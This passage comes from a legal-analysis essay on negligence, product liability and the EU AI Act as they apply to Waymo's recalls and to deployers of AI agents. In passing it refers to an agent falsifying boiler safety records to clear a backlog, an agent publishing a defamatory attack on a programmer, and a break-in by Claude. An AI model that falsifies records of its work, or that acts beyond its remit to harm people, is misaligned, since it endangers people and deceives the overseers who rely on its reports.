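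| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates all 3,871 affected cars and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two new recalls |

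In May, the cars drove between cones because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The June update was meant to correct both faults and to slow a car when it might be in a construction zone.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on another freeway, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California banned Waymo from state freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". It said the incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*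 reports. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but kept driving on city streets.

The two recalls appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no fix for that fault when it filed the recall, and it reported no collisions or injuries from it. The other concerned police directing traffic by hand at intersections. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished the update for this fault on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

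### The same fault in every car

As with the GPT-4o update, one software release can put the same fault into thousands of cars within days. In the school bus filing, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. Because the cars run the same software, seven of them driving into closed lanes on one day is much less surprising than seven human drivers doing so.

A fleet operator also discovers a shared fault sooner. If the fault makes a car malfunction once every ten years on average, the owner of a single car might never learn of it, but a fleet of 4,488 would have more than one incident a day. The first incident is also a warning about every other car. This inference is stronger than Lord Normand's about elms in *Caminer*, because Waymo's cars share the same software, while elms are only related.

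### Finding a defect and dealing with it

The duty to find a defect concerns how well the deployer tested and monitored its system. Waymo would probably do well here in the freeway cases, because its safety committee began reviewing the 19 April incidents the next day. But once a deployer knows of a danger, good monitoring is no longer enough, as the lost follow-up at Newcastle showed.

In *Noble v Harrison*, Rowlatt J allowed an owner a reasonable time to repair a known danger. That time should depend partly on whether people remain exposed until the repair is made. An owner waiting for a tree surgeon can fence off the ground under the tree, and Waymo has often taken similar precautions. It kept its cars off freeways in the spring. In another 2026 recall, over flooded roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a repair, according to NHTSA. In Austin, it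 relied on the repair and rejected the temporary restriction the school district had asked for.

The timing in November is harder to defend. If Waymo reviewed the autumn incidents as quickly as those in April, it knew by Friday 6 November that the June repair had not been enough. Pausing freeway rides that weekend would have prevented the three incidents on Monday. Nobody was hurt, so there was no damage to support a negligence claim, but a road worker injured that Monday would have had a strong argument that Waymo should have paused sooner.

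A company that keeps finding its cars in closed lanes knows they are dangerous there, even if it has not yet found the software error, just as the A45 surveyor did not have to identify the fungus. So even if the autumn incidents had a new cause, as Waymo might argue, that would not make them a new latent defect.

A failed repair should also make the deployer more cautious about the next one. Waymo would need about 3,000 error-free encounters with closed lanes to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. It could run many of them in simulation or on a closed track before carrying passengers on freeways again.

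### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's own safety analysis covers about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. For crashes causing serious injury or death, Waymo estimates a reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, which implies about three instead of 58.

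The human figures estimate how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published on Waymo's research site, derives human crash rates from police reports and state mileage data, and matches them to the types of vehicle and road and the places where Waymo drove. The analysis counts crashes regardless of fault. The human average also includes drunk and tired drivers, so a vehicle that is safer than the average driver may not be safer than a careful one.

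Waymo chose the method and published the results, but they have some outside support. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The gap is large, but smaller than the one Waymo found.

The type of road is a more serious limitation for the freeway fault. In March 2026, Waymo said its human benchmarks were for surface streets, which exclude freeways. Comparisons with those benchmarks cannot show how safely the cars drive on freeways, let alone around closed lanes.

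### Whether a good average answers a claim about a known defect

No reported decision seems to address this defence for a driverless fleet, but ordinary negligence principles suggest it would usually fail. A court would ask whether Waymo took reasonable precautions against the danger that hurt the claimant. A driver who injures someone by running a red light could hardly defend the claim by pointing to twenty years without an accident. The judge found Surrey County Council's inspections inadequate even though nearly all of its 2 million trees had stayed standing.

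An average can also hide a dangerous fault. Suppose Waymo's cars had seriously injured two road workers in separate crashes in closed lanes. Serious crashes would have risen from about three to five, and the reduction in them would have fallen from 95% to about 91%. That would still be an excellent record, but it would be almost no help in judging whether Waymo should have kept its cars away from roadworks.

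Before deciding on the school bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison is more relevant than the overall crash rate, but it is not decisive either. A dangerous practice is not reasonable just because many human drivers engage in it. Updating thousands of cars is also much easier than retraining thousands of people, and under Hand's formula that lower burden makes inaction harder to excuse.

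The record would help Waymo more if the company had not known of the defect. The record would then be some evidence that Waymo tests and monitors its cars well, and that a fault it missed was hard to find. The claimant could still point to a specific check that Waymo should have made.

Waymo issued a recall to address its cars' behaviour around buses, despite its good safety record. In the statement announcing the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries but accepted that the cars' behaviour "should be better".

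### The cost of stopping

The record matters most when the proposed precaution is to stop the service. If Waymo's cars are safer than the drivers who would replace them, taking them off the road will lead to some crashes and possibly deaths. Waymo estimates that its fleet, which drives more than 4 million miles a week, prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, halting the whole fleet for 30 days would lead to nearly four more such crashes. If a fault would cause only one serious crash a year, stopping every car for a month to repair it would do far more harm than good.

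English courts could take this into account as part of the social value of the activity, one of the factors Lord Hoffmann listed in *Tomlinson*. In Hand's formula, the extra crashes would count towards the burden of the precaution. No court has had to weigh lives in this way for a driverless fleet. The estimate also assumes that passengers would otherwise travel in cars with average drivers, though some would take a bus or stay at home.

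The argument is much weaker against a limited restriction. Austin accounts for about 8% of the miles in Waymo's analysis. Stopping there for four hours every weekday would have removed about 1% of the fleet's driving, assuming that driving was spread evenly through the week. By Waymo's estimate, that would mean one extra serious-injury crash in a little over two years. The restriction would have been justified if it saved about one child from serious injury in the same period. None of the reported passes injured anyone, so it is uncertain whether the restriction would have prevented such an injury. But the added risk was small enough that Waymo needed good evidence that its repair worked before refusing.

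California previously ordered a wider withdrawal by another company, Cruise. A California State Assembly paper notes that Cruise lost its permits to offer driverless rides and to test without a human operator. Waymo lost only its access to freeways. Its passengers can still take slower routes through the city, where the evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers is strongest.

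## Monitoring duties written into European Union law

The European Union's AI Act sets some inspection duties in advance, whereas a court hearing a negligence claim decides after the harm what the defendant should have checked. The Act will require certain deployers to monitor their AI systems and to stop using them when a danger appears, even if nobody has been harmed yet. The new Product Liability Directive will let people injured by defective software claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless.

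Suppose a retailer starts using a newly released recruitment agent in January 2028 to rank applicants for shop jobs and reject the weakest. In March the vendor replaces the model behind it, and the agent starts rejecting good applicants who have taken a career break, many of them mothers. The retailer is the deployer, and the vendor is the developer, which the EU AI Act calls a "provider". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses a similar recruitment system and the kinds of change that could bring new duties.

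### Which deployers the Act covers

Article 26 applies to deployers of "high-risk" AI systems. According to Schnurr, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that must undergo an independent assessment under EU safety law. It can also be high-risk if its purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Screening job applicants is on the list, so Article 26 covers the retailer.

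The definition of a deployer reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who runs an agent as a hobby, as the operator of MJ Rathbun may have done, would therefore have no duties under Article 26.

The property manager's agent is probably not high-risk either, because arranging repairs in rented flats is not a listed purpose. Someone could die because of its false boiler records, whereas the usual harm from the recruitment agent's mistakes is a lost job. At Witley, the council's duty depended on how much harm that particular lime tree could do, but the Act relies mainly on categories. Categories are easier to apply in advance but can miss a dangerous system with an ordinary purpose.

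General-purpose tools are harder to classify. Schnurr gives the example of a company whose personnel staff use a general AI assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates. It is unclear whether this makes the assistant a high-risk system. An agent connected to the company's records might start contributing to hiring decisions without anyone having chosen that use. Schnurr thinks the Act's rule on changes of purpose is poorly suited to such an agent, because the rule assumes somebody made a deliberate choice.

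### What Article 26 requires

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the official text. Before and during use, the retailer must take steps to ensure that it uses the agent according to the vendor's instructions. It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the agent's input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell applicants that it is using the agent.

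While the agent is running, the retailer must monitor it on the basis of the instructions. If it has "reason to consider" that using the agent as instructed may create a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must do two things:

- tell the vendor or distributor, and the national regulator, without undue delay
- suspend use of the agent.

If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the regulator.

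The phrase "reason to consider" resembles the "reasonable grounds to believe" in the Occupiers' Liability Act 1984, a test that may not cover an occupier who has never looked. Article 26 largely avoids that problem because it makes monitoring a separate duty. A retailer that never looks at the agent's decisions is already in breach. Lord Reid similarly expected owners to look at their trees before they had any reason for concern.

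The duty to suspend is also stricter than anything the tree cases clearly established. In Austin, Waymo relied on its software repair and refused to keep its cars off the road at school times. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to see a relevant risk cannot keep the system running while it waits for a repair. A trivial fault would probably not trigger this duty, because EU product law defines a product's risk as one beyond what is reasonable and acceptable.

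The retailer must keep the automatic logs it controls from the agent for at least six months, and longer if the agent's purpose makes that appropriate. Six months can be too short. Anthropic found Claude's January break-in only in August, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the record of it. A rejected applicant may also take more than six months to suspect the agent and find a lawyer.

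### What the developer must do

The vendor's monitoring duty is wider. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, the vendor must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that the agent still complies with the Act. Some of that data may come from deployers. With data from a thousand shops, a vendor could notice the March fault, which a small shop with five applicants a month could hardly detect.

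Where relevant, the developer must also study how its system interacts with others. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses the estimate to decide when to raise an alarm. If an update makes the first system more accurate, the second may perform worse, even though it is unchanged, because the scores it receives no longer mean what they did when its developer tested it. Either developer could miss this if it looked only at its own system.

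Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents to the regulator in the country where they happened. Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents* gives a general deadline of 15 days after the developer becomes aware of the incident, and two days in certain cases. A deployer that can't reach the developer must follow these reporting rules itself. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that the reports should give regulators early warning of harmful patterns.

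The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the agent's treatment of career breaks amounts to unlawful sex discrimination, the vendor would probably have to report it. Rejecting good applicants at random would probably not count as a serious incident.

### When the duties begin

Companies do not have to comply with Article 26 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed purpose, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by safety law.

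The reporting duty starts on a different date, 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, because the Omnibus postponed only part of the Act. But the postponed part includes the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect before those rules apply.

Older systems have an exemption that could last for years. If the vendor had first sold its agent in November 2027, neither the vendor nor the retailer would have to comply with these duties unless the agent's design changed significantly after 2 December. The exemption depends on when the vendor sold the first copy of that type and model, so it would also cover a shop that bought an unchanged copy in 2030. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

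This exemption does not account well for drift. Replacing the model in March 2028 might well count as a significant design change, but a new kind of applicant, a much larger workload or a bad habit stored in the agent's memory might not, even though each could make the agent more harmful.

### Whether the Act sets an inspection interval

Article 26 does not specify how often a deployer must check its system, but the developer's instructions might. Article 13, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires those instructions to describe any necessary maintenance and care measures, "including their frequency". If the vendor wrote that the retailer must check the agent's decisions every month, the retailer would have to do so because it must follow the instructions. The vendor may not have to include such a check, however, since "maintenance and care" could mean only technical upkeep.

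For the vendor, a short interval makes it easier to blame the retailer for a late discovery, but a long one makes the agent cheaper to run and easier to sell. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 26 and, by 2 September 2027, guidance on the developer's monitoring plan. Both could suggest intervals, though neither the Act nor the Omnibus requires them to.

What the retailer checks may matter more than how often it checks. Suppose 400 people apply each week, 40 of whom have taken a career break. Before the update, the agent rejected 60% of applicants, whether or not they had taken a break. After the update, it rejects 90% of those who have.

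| Weekly rejections | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a career break (40) | 24 | 36 |
| All applicants (400) | 240, or 60% | 252, or 63% |

If nothing had changed, the agent would still reject at least 252 applicants in about one week in eight by chance, so a manager watching only the total would have no reason to worry. But it would reject 36 or more of the 40 in only about one week in 35,000. Comparing the two groups would expose the fault within a week or so, after about 12 wrongful rejections. If the retailer compared them only every six months, there could be more than 300 wrongful rejections before it found the fault.

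The update itself should be a trigger for this comparison, whenever the next monthly check is due.

### Claims against the maker of defective software

Regulators are the main enforcers of the AI Act. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers compensation from manufacturers, and national legislatures must put it into their own law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products.

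The new directive treats software as a product, whether customers run it on their machines or use it over the internet, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. Liability is strict, but a claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts deciding this must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

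Manufacturers can normally defend against a claim by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose that defence when the defect comes from software within their control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer keeps control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else. The recruitment vendor therefore could not avoid liability by proving that its agent worked perfectly until March.

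An undiscoverable defect is still a defence, as it was in *Noble v Harrison*, but the test is much harder to meet. A manufacturer must prove that even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. Individual countries may remove this defence for certain products.

### Easier proof, but only for some kinds of harm

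Someone injured by software may have even less evidence to examine than the stump in *Ivancic*, since the manufacturer holds most of it. Under the directive, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. Mithani was allowed, but not required, to draw a similar inference from the missing evidence about the A45 survey.

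The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A recital gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

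These rules would help the weekend guest poisoned by the faulty boiler but would do almost nothing for the rejected applicants. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss by themselves, so an applicant who lost a year's wages would have no claim under it, though one with a medically recognised psychological injury might.

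The AI Act requires monitoring of the recruitment agent, but the directive gives most of the people the agent harms no right to compensation. Article 26 probably does not require anyone to monitor the boiler agent, even though that agent can cause the kind of injury the directive covers.

### When a deployer counts as the manufacturer

An ordinary deployer usually falls outside the directive, which allows claims against manufacturers and others in the supply chain, such as importers, distributors and some online platforms. A retailer that only uses the vendor's agent has none of these roles.

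A deployer can become a manufacturer by substantially modifying the agent outside the vendor's control and then putting it into service. Where product safety law does not define a substantial modification, a change qualifies if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

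Schnurr describes a personnel department that uses a recruitment system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that judges candidates from videos. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably count as a substantial modification under the AI Act. The company would then have the duties of a developer, including a new assessment of whether the system complies. It is less clear whether adjusting the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings would count as a substantial modification.

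The vendor's March update raises the same question. Schnurr says the answer depends largely on whether the original assessment anticipated such a change. For systems that keep learning by themselves, *Recital 128* similarly excludes changes that the developer planned and assessed beforehand. A developer can therefore avoid repeated assessments by describing future changes broadly at the start, although a broad description should require more initial testing.

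A deployer can also be a manufacturer without modifying anyone's product, because the directive's definition includes a company that develops a product for its own use. Waymo would be the clearest example if it ran its cars in the EU. The property manager might be another, because it built its agent around a model it had bought access to. If a court treated it as the agent's manufacturer, the guest would not have to prove that a reasonable inspection would have found the false entries.

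### What the withdrawn directive left to national law

The European Commission had proposed separate rules for fault-based claims. Its draft AI Liability Directive of September 2022 would have let courts presume causation under certain conditions and order AI companies to produce evidence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Under the 2022 text, courts could apply that presumption against a deployer that had failed to monitor or suspend its system as the AI Act required. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that a later revision would have increased deployers' responsibility.

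Governments could not agree on the proposed AI Liability Directive. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the Commission announced it would likely withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". One European Parliament committee had called the law premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October.

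Claims against ordinary deployers therefore depend on national law. The Product Liability Directive leaves national rules on fault in place, so a rejected applicant could still sue the retailer under those rules or discrimination law. But each country decides what counts as carelessness, who has to prove it and how easily a claimant can get the logs, so two people harmed by the same agent in different countries could get different results.

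### Whether a breach would prove negligence

Article 26 does not specify how a breach affects a claim for compensation. In Germany, section 823(2) of the Civil Code makes a person liable for culpably breaking a law intended to protect others. A German court would first have to decide whether Article 26 is such a law. Courts elsewhere might treat a breach only as evidence of carelessness.

That evidence could be strong, because Article 26 requires much of what a careful deployer would do anyway and is meant to protect people like the applicants. A retailer that ignored the instructions and checked nothing would struggle to explain why that was reasonable.

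But the applicants would normally still have to prove causation. Suppose the instructions told the retailer only to watch the overall rejection rate, and it didn't. The rate rose by only three percentage points, so watching it might not have led anyone to look further. The claim could then fail for the same reason as in *Micklewright*, unless the applicants showed that reasonable care required a comparison between groups. A failure to keep logs would not cause a wrongful rejection either, though a court might hold the missing evidence against the retailer.

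The retailer could comply with Article 26 and still be liable, because the article expressly leaves other duties under national law in place. Witley Parish Council lost even though it had reportedly followed national guidelines. If the retailer already knew that the agent was mistreating people with career breaks, following the vendor's instructions would be a poor excuse for continuing to use it.

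A recruiter cannot breach Article 26 before December 2027, but a claimant could still cite its published text as evidence of sensible practice. The recruiter would reply that lawmakers deliberately gave companies more time. That seems a good defence for not following detailed procedures, but a weaker one for ignoring an obvious fault.

### Colorado's narrower approach

Colorado originally chose an approach closer to Europe's. Its 2024 AI Act would have required deployers of certain high-risk systems to manage their risks, as Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains. The Act also included a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

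Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI Act on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect. The new law removed that duty and, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the requirement for impact assessments. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says that date depends on the state attorney general finishing the necessary rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

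Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, including job applicants. Deployers must give notice, keep records and provide for human review. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* gives the record-keeping period as three years, which is six times the European minimum, and reports that people can get a plain-language explanation of a decision.

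A deployer that waits for applicants to complain resembles the council in *Cook v Swansea*, which gritted its car park only when somebody reported ice. Waiting saves the deployer the cost of inspecting, and an applicant may well spot a mistake about their own career. But each applicant sees only one rejection, and even a correct explanation of it would not reveal that the agent had started rejecting nine in ten people with a career break. The retailer could have learned that from its own records in a week.

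## How courts may treat deployers: the 2026 UK legal statement and the case for strict liability

England has no general statute on harm caused by AI. After the boiler poisoning, the weekend guest would rely mainly on the law of negligence, as would a driver hit by a falling tree. In July 2026, a panel of lawyers led by a senior judge published its view of how that law applies to AI.

### The taskforce and its statement

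The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce released its 130-page *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* on 7 July, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The taskforce's chairman is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of England's most senior judges. The taskforce lists six barristers as drafters and eight outside experts they consulted. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team had deliberately avoided saying what the law should be.

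The statement is not law, and judges can disagree with it. But English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out, so this one is likely to carry some weight.

The taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous". A&O Shearman explain that because of this autonomy, nobody can reliably predict the output from the input, the reasoning is opaque, and users have limited control over the result. The definition covers both a spam filter and an agent that pays contractors. The difference between them matters when a court decides how much care each one needed.

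The taskforce expects careless users of AI and developers of narrow applications to be liable more often than the companies behind general-purpose models, which will usually not be liable for uses they could not have foreseen. A&O Shearman describe the businesses in between as the "squeezed middle", because they may have to pay for a harm without a contract that lets them recover the money from the AI company.

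### An agent is not an employee

If a human clerk had marked the overdue boiler checks as complete, the property manager would probably have been liable to the guest, however well it had supervised the clerk. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work.

The taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI. An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee has committed a legal wrong, and an AI cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. If an agent does the clerk's job, the guest has to prove that the company or one of its employees was careless. A company could therefore reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with an agent, even if the agent made the same mistakes as often.

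An employer is still liable for employees who use AI carelessly. If one of the property manager's employees had read a contractor's letter about the missing visits and ignored it, the guest could rely on that employee's negligence.

American courts might go further. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that they could plausibly extend an employer's liability to AI agents acting on behalf of their designers or users. They would then have to decide what counts as carelessness by an agent. Comparing the agent with a careful human would not always give a sensible answer, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes than any clerk might still make one that no clerk would.

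The taskforce identified a second route to liability without personal fault, which it had not discussed in its draft. Some duties are non-delegable, meaning that a person who hires someone else to do the work remains responsible for whether it is done carefully. Hospitals owe such a duty to patients, and employers to staff. In the taskforce's example, a National Health Service trust uses a company's diagnostic tool, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. The trust could be liable even if it had taken every reasonable step, though it could seek a contribution from the developer.

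Most strangers have no such relationship with a deployer. Work that endangers people using a highway may be an exception, since *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) includes it among the non-delegable duties. That might help someone injured by a road-repair robot, but not the guest.

### Acts that nobody chose

The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm caused by an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons quotes this passage in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* and infers that developers are more likely to be liable when their systems are more autonomous.

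Freshfields and Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, both present the passage as part of the discussion of causation, although read alone it sounds close to strict liability. That discussion concerns whether the agent's own decision breaks the link between a company's conduct and the harm. On that reading, the guest must still prove that the property manager was careless, and the manager then can't escape liability by blaming the agent. Lavy's comments support this reading, since he accepted that a "liability gap" may exist where harm follows from a reasonable deployment.

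The taskforce compares an autonomous AI with a child. A child's harmful act, even a deliberate one, does not usually break the chain of causation. The comparison fits deployers well because English law does not make parents automatically liable for what their children do, but it can hold them liable for careless supervision.

The taskforce thinks that developers and deployers will seldom be liable when an outsider deliberately misuses an AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. Similarly, the law does not generally hold a knife manufacturer responsible when a buyer stabs someone, even though the manufacturer knows that some buyers may do so. A&O Shearman doubts the analogy because a powerful AI model, if misused, could do far more damage than a knife.

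How much a deployer must supervise an agent depends partly on the agent's capabilities, limitations and level of autonomy. The taskforce refers in substance to supervision that a company "exercised or should have exercised", so a deployer could not defend itself by saying it never looked. This resembles constructive notice in the tree cases, although the taskforce was discussing AI in general and did not base the point on those cases.

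The legal statement is more specific about professionals, such as lawyers and doctors. They are likely to be negligent if they use an AI system without checking that it suits the task, or fail to oversee its output. They may even be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have. By the same reasoning, a deployer might be careless if it had more logs than its staff could read and did not use software to search them.

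### The exact act, or only its general kind

After an accident, the injured person will describe the danger broadly and the defendant narrowly. The guest would say that the property manager should have expected its agent to record unfinished work as finished. The manager would reply that nobody could have expected the agent to falsify boiler checks to clear a backlog. Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them could decide the case.

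The taskforce's phrase "acts of the kind in question" favours the guest. But a court could instead rely on the taskforce's view, also reported by Mandagere, that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure genuinely difficult to predict.

English courts already take a fairly broad view of what is foreseeable when someone suffers physical injury. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) cites *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), in which two boys jacked up an abandoned boat to repair it and it fell on one of them, badly injuring him. The council that owned the land accepted that a child might fall through the rotten planks, but said it could not have foreseen this accident. The House of Lords held the council liable because children were likely to meddle with the boat and get hurt somehow.

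In the United States, foreseeability can arise at three stages of a negligence claim. When deciding breach, courts generally do not ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two equally drunk friends drive home and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they created the same risk. When deciding whether the harm was too remote, courts look more closely at what happened, though it is normally enough that the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk.

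Abungu is most concerned about duty, because a judge who finds no duty can end the case before a jury hears it. At this stage, Oregon courts effectively presume that harm was foreseeable, Iowa courts presume it unless there are strong policy reasons against a duty, and New York courts examine the details of each case. Courts in these states also decided *Taylor*, *Meyers* and *Ivancic*. If Abungu is right, somebody injured by an agent could more easily establish a duty in Oregon than in New York.

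Abungu proposes that courts treat all personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable when deciding whether its developer owed a duty. In one example, a hospital's scheduling agent moves an urgent heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the agent's planning interacted with the hospital's data in a way nobody could have foreseen. Under Abungu's rule, this argument would not defeat the claim at the duty stage. The developer could still persuade a jury that it had been careful, or that the harm was too remote.

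The proposal is based on the idea that developers choose to make their systems unpredictable. They could use simpler and more transparent methods, such as decision trees, but prefer complex models because they perform better. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let developers use that unpredictability as a defence.

This argument seems right about responsibility but overstates how much choice developers have. No decision tree could handle a tenant's rambling email about a boiler, so for many tasks the only realistic alternative to an unpredictable agent is no agent. The developer's real decision is whether to release such a system at all, which is closer to the concern behind strict liability than to foreseeability.

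Abungu's proposal covers only developers and personal injury. A deployer chooses the agent's permissions and how closely to watch it, though not how the model works. A company that lets an agent change safety records without supervision is therefore also in a weak position to claim it did not know what the agent might do.

A broad description of the danger still needs a limit, because everybody knows that an AI agent may do something harmful, and if that were enough, every harm it caused would be foreseeable. One sensible limit is to require a description specific enough that a careful deployer would have known from it what to check. A deployer who considers that "the agent may record jobs as finished when they are not" would know to compare the agent's records with contractors' invoices, but "the agent may malfunction" does not suggest any particular check. No court has adopted this test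 for AI, but it fits the reason for requiring foreseeability, which is that people can only take precautions against dangers they can recognise.

### Proving what caused the harm

The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. The claim in *Caminer* failed this test. The taskforce thinks the test will generally work for AI, but discusses several alternatives for cases where proof is difficult.

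One of them, material contribution, helps when several careless parties together cause a single harm. Suppose five companies carelessly let their agents flood a hospital's emergency booking system, each sending 1,000 requests a minute. The system fails at 3,000 requests a minute, and a patient cannot get help in time. No company could have caused the failure alone, but any four of them would have. Under the usual test, each could say that its carelessness made no difference. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that in such cases it may be enough that each company materially contributed to the damage. The taskforce saw no reason in principle why courts could not apply this to AI.

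A more generous exception comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), which concerned workers who had developed a fatal cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. It was scientifically impossible to prove whose asbestos had caused the disease, so the House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. The taskforce suggests that a court might take a similar approach if an AI's opacity made normal proof impossible. This is much less certain, because courts have not applied the exception outside personal injury.

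A court may hold missing logs against a deployer. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a shipping company had not measured the noise its crew worked in. The Court of Appeal said that when a defendant's own breach has made proof difficult, judges should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. The taskforce thinks the same could apply to a company that should have recorded an AI system's inputs but did not. A deployer that keeps no logs may therefore be worse off in court than one whose logs are incomplete.

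Experts can also rerun an agent, which they could never do with a fallen tree. If the property manager has kept the old version of the boiler agent, experts might run it through the same backlog a hundred times and see how often a weekly check would have exposed the false entries. A&O Shearman say the taskforce expects simulations with different inputs or guardrails to help prove causation.

### When an agent publishes a falsehood

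An agent can also damage someone's reputation, as MJ Rathbun did when it attacked the volunteer programmer Scott Shambaugh. In its final statement, the taskforce suggests that a person is a publisher of a defamatory statement if they "participated in, or authorised" its publication. According to Mishcon de Reya, a person is more likely to be a publisher if they reviewed the text beforehand, or deliberately used the AI to publish to the public in the course of business.

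Under English law, the operator of MJ Rathbun would have an argument on both points, since they say they did not read the post before it was published and were apparently not running a business. But they had clearly authorised the agent to publish posts, though perhaps not to attack a named person. The result might again depend on how broadly a court described the act.

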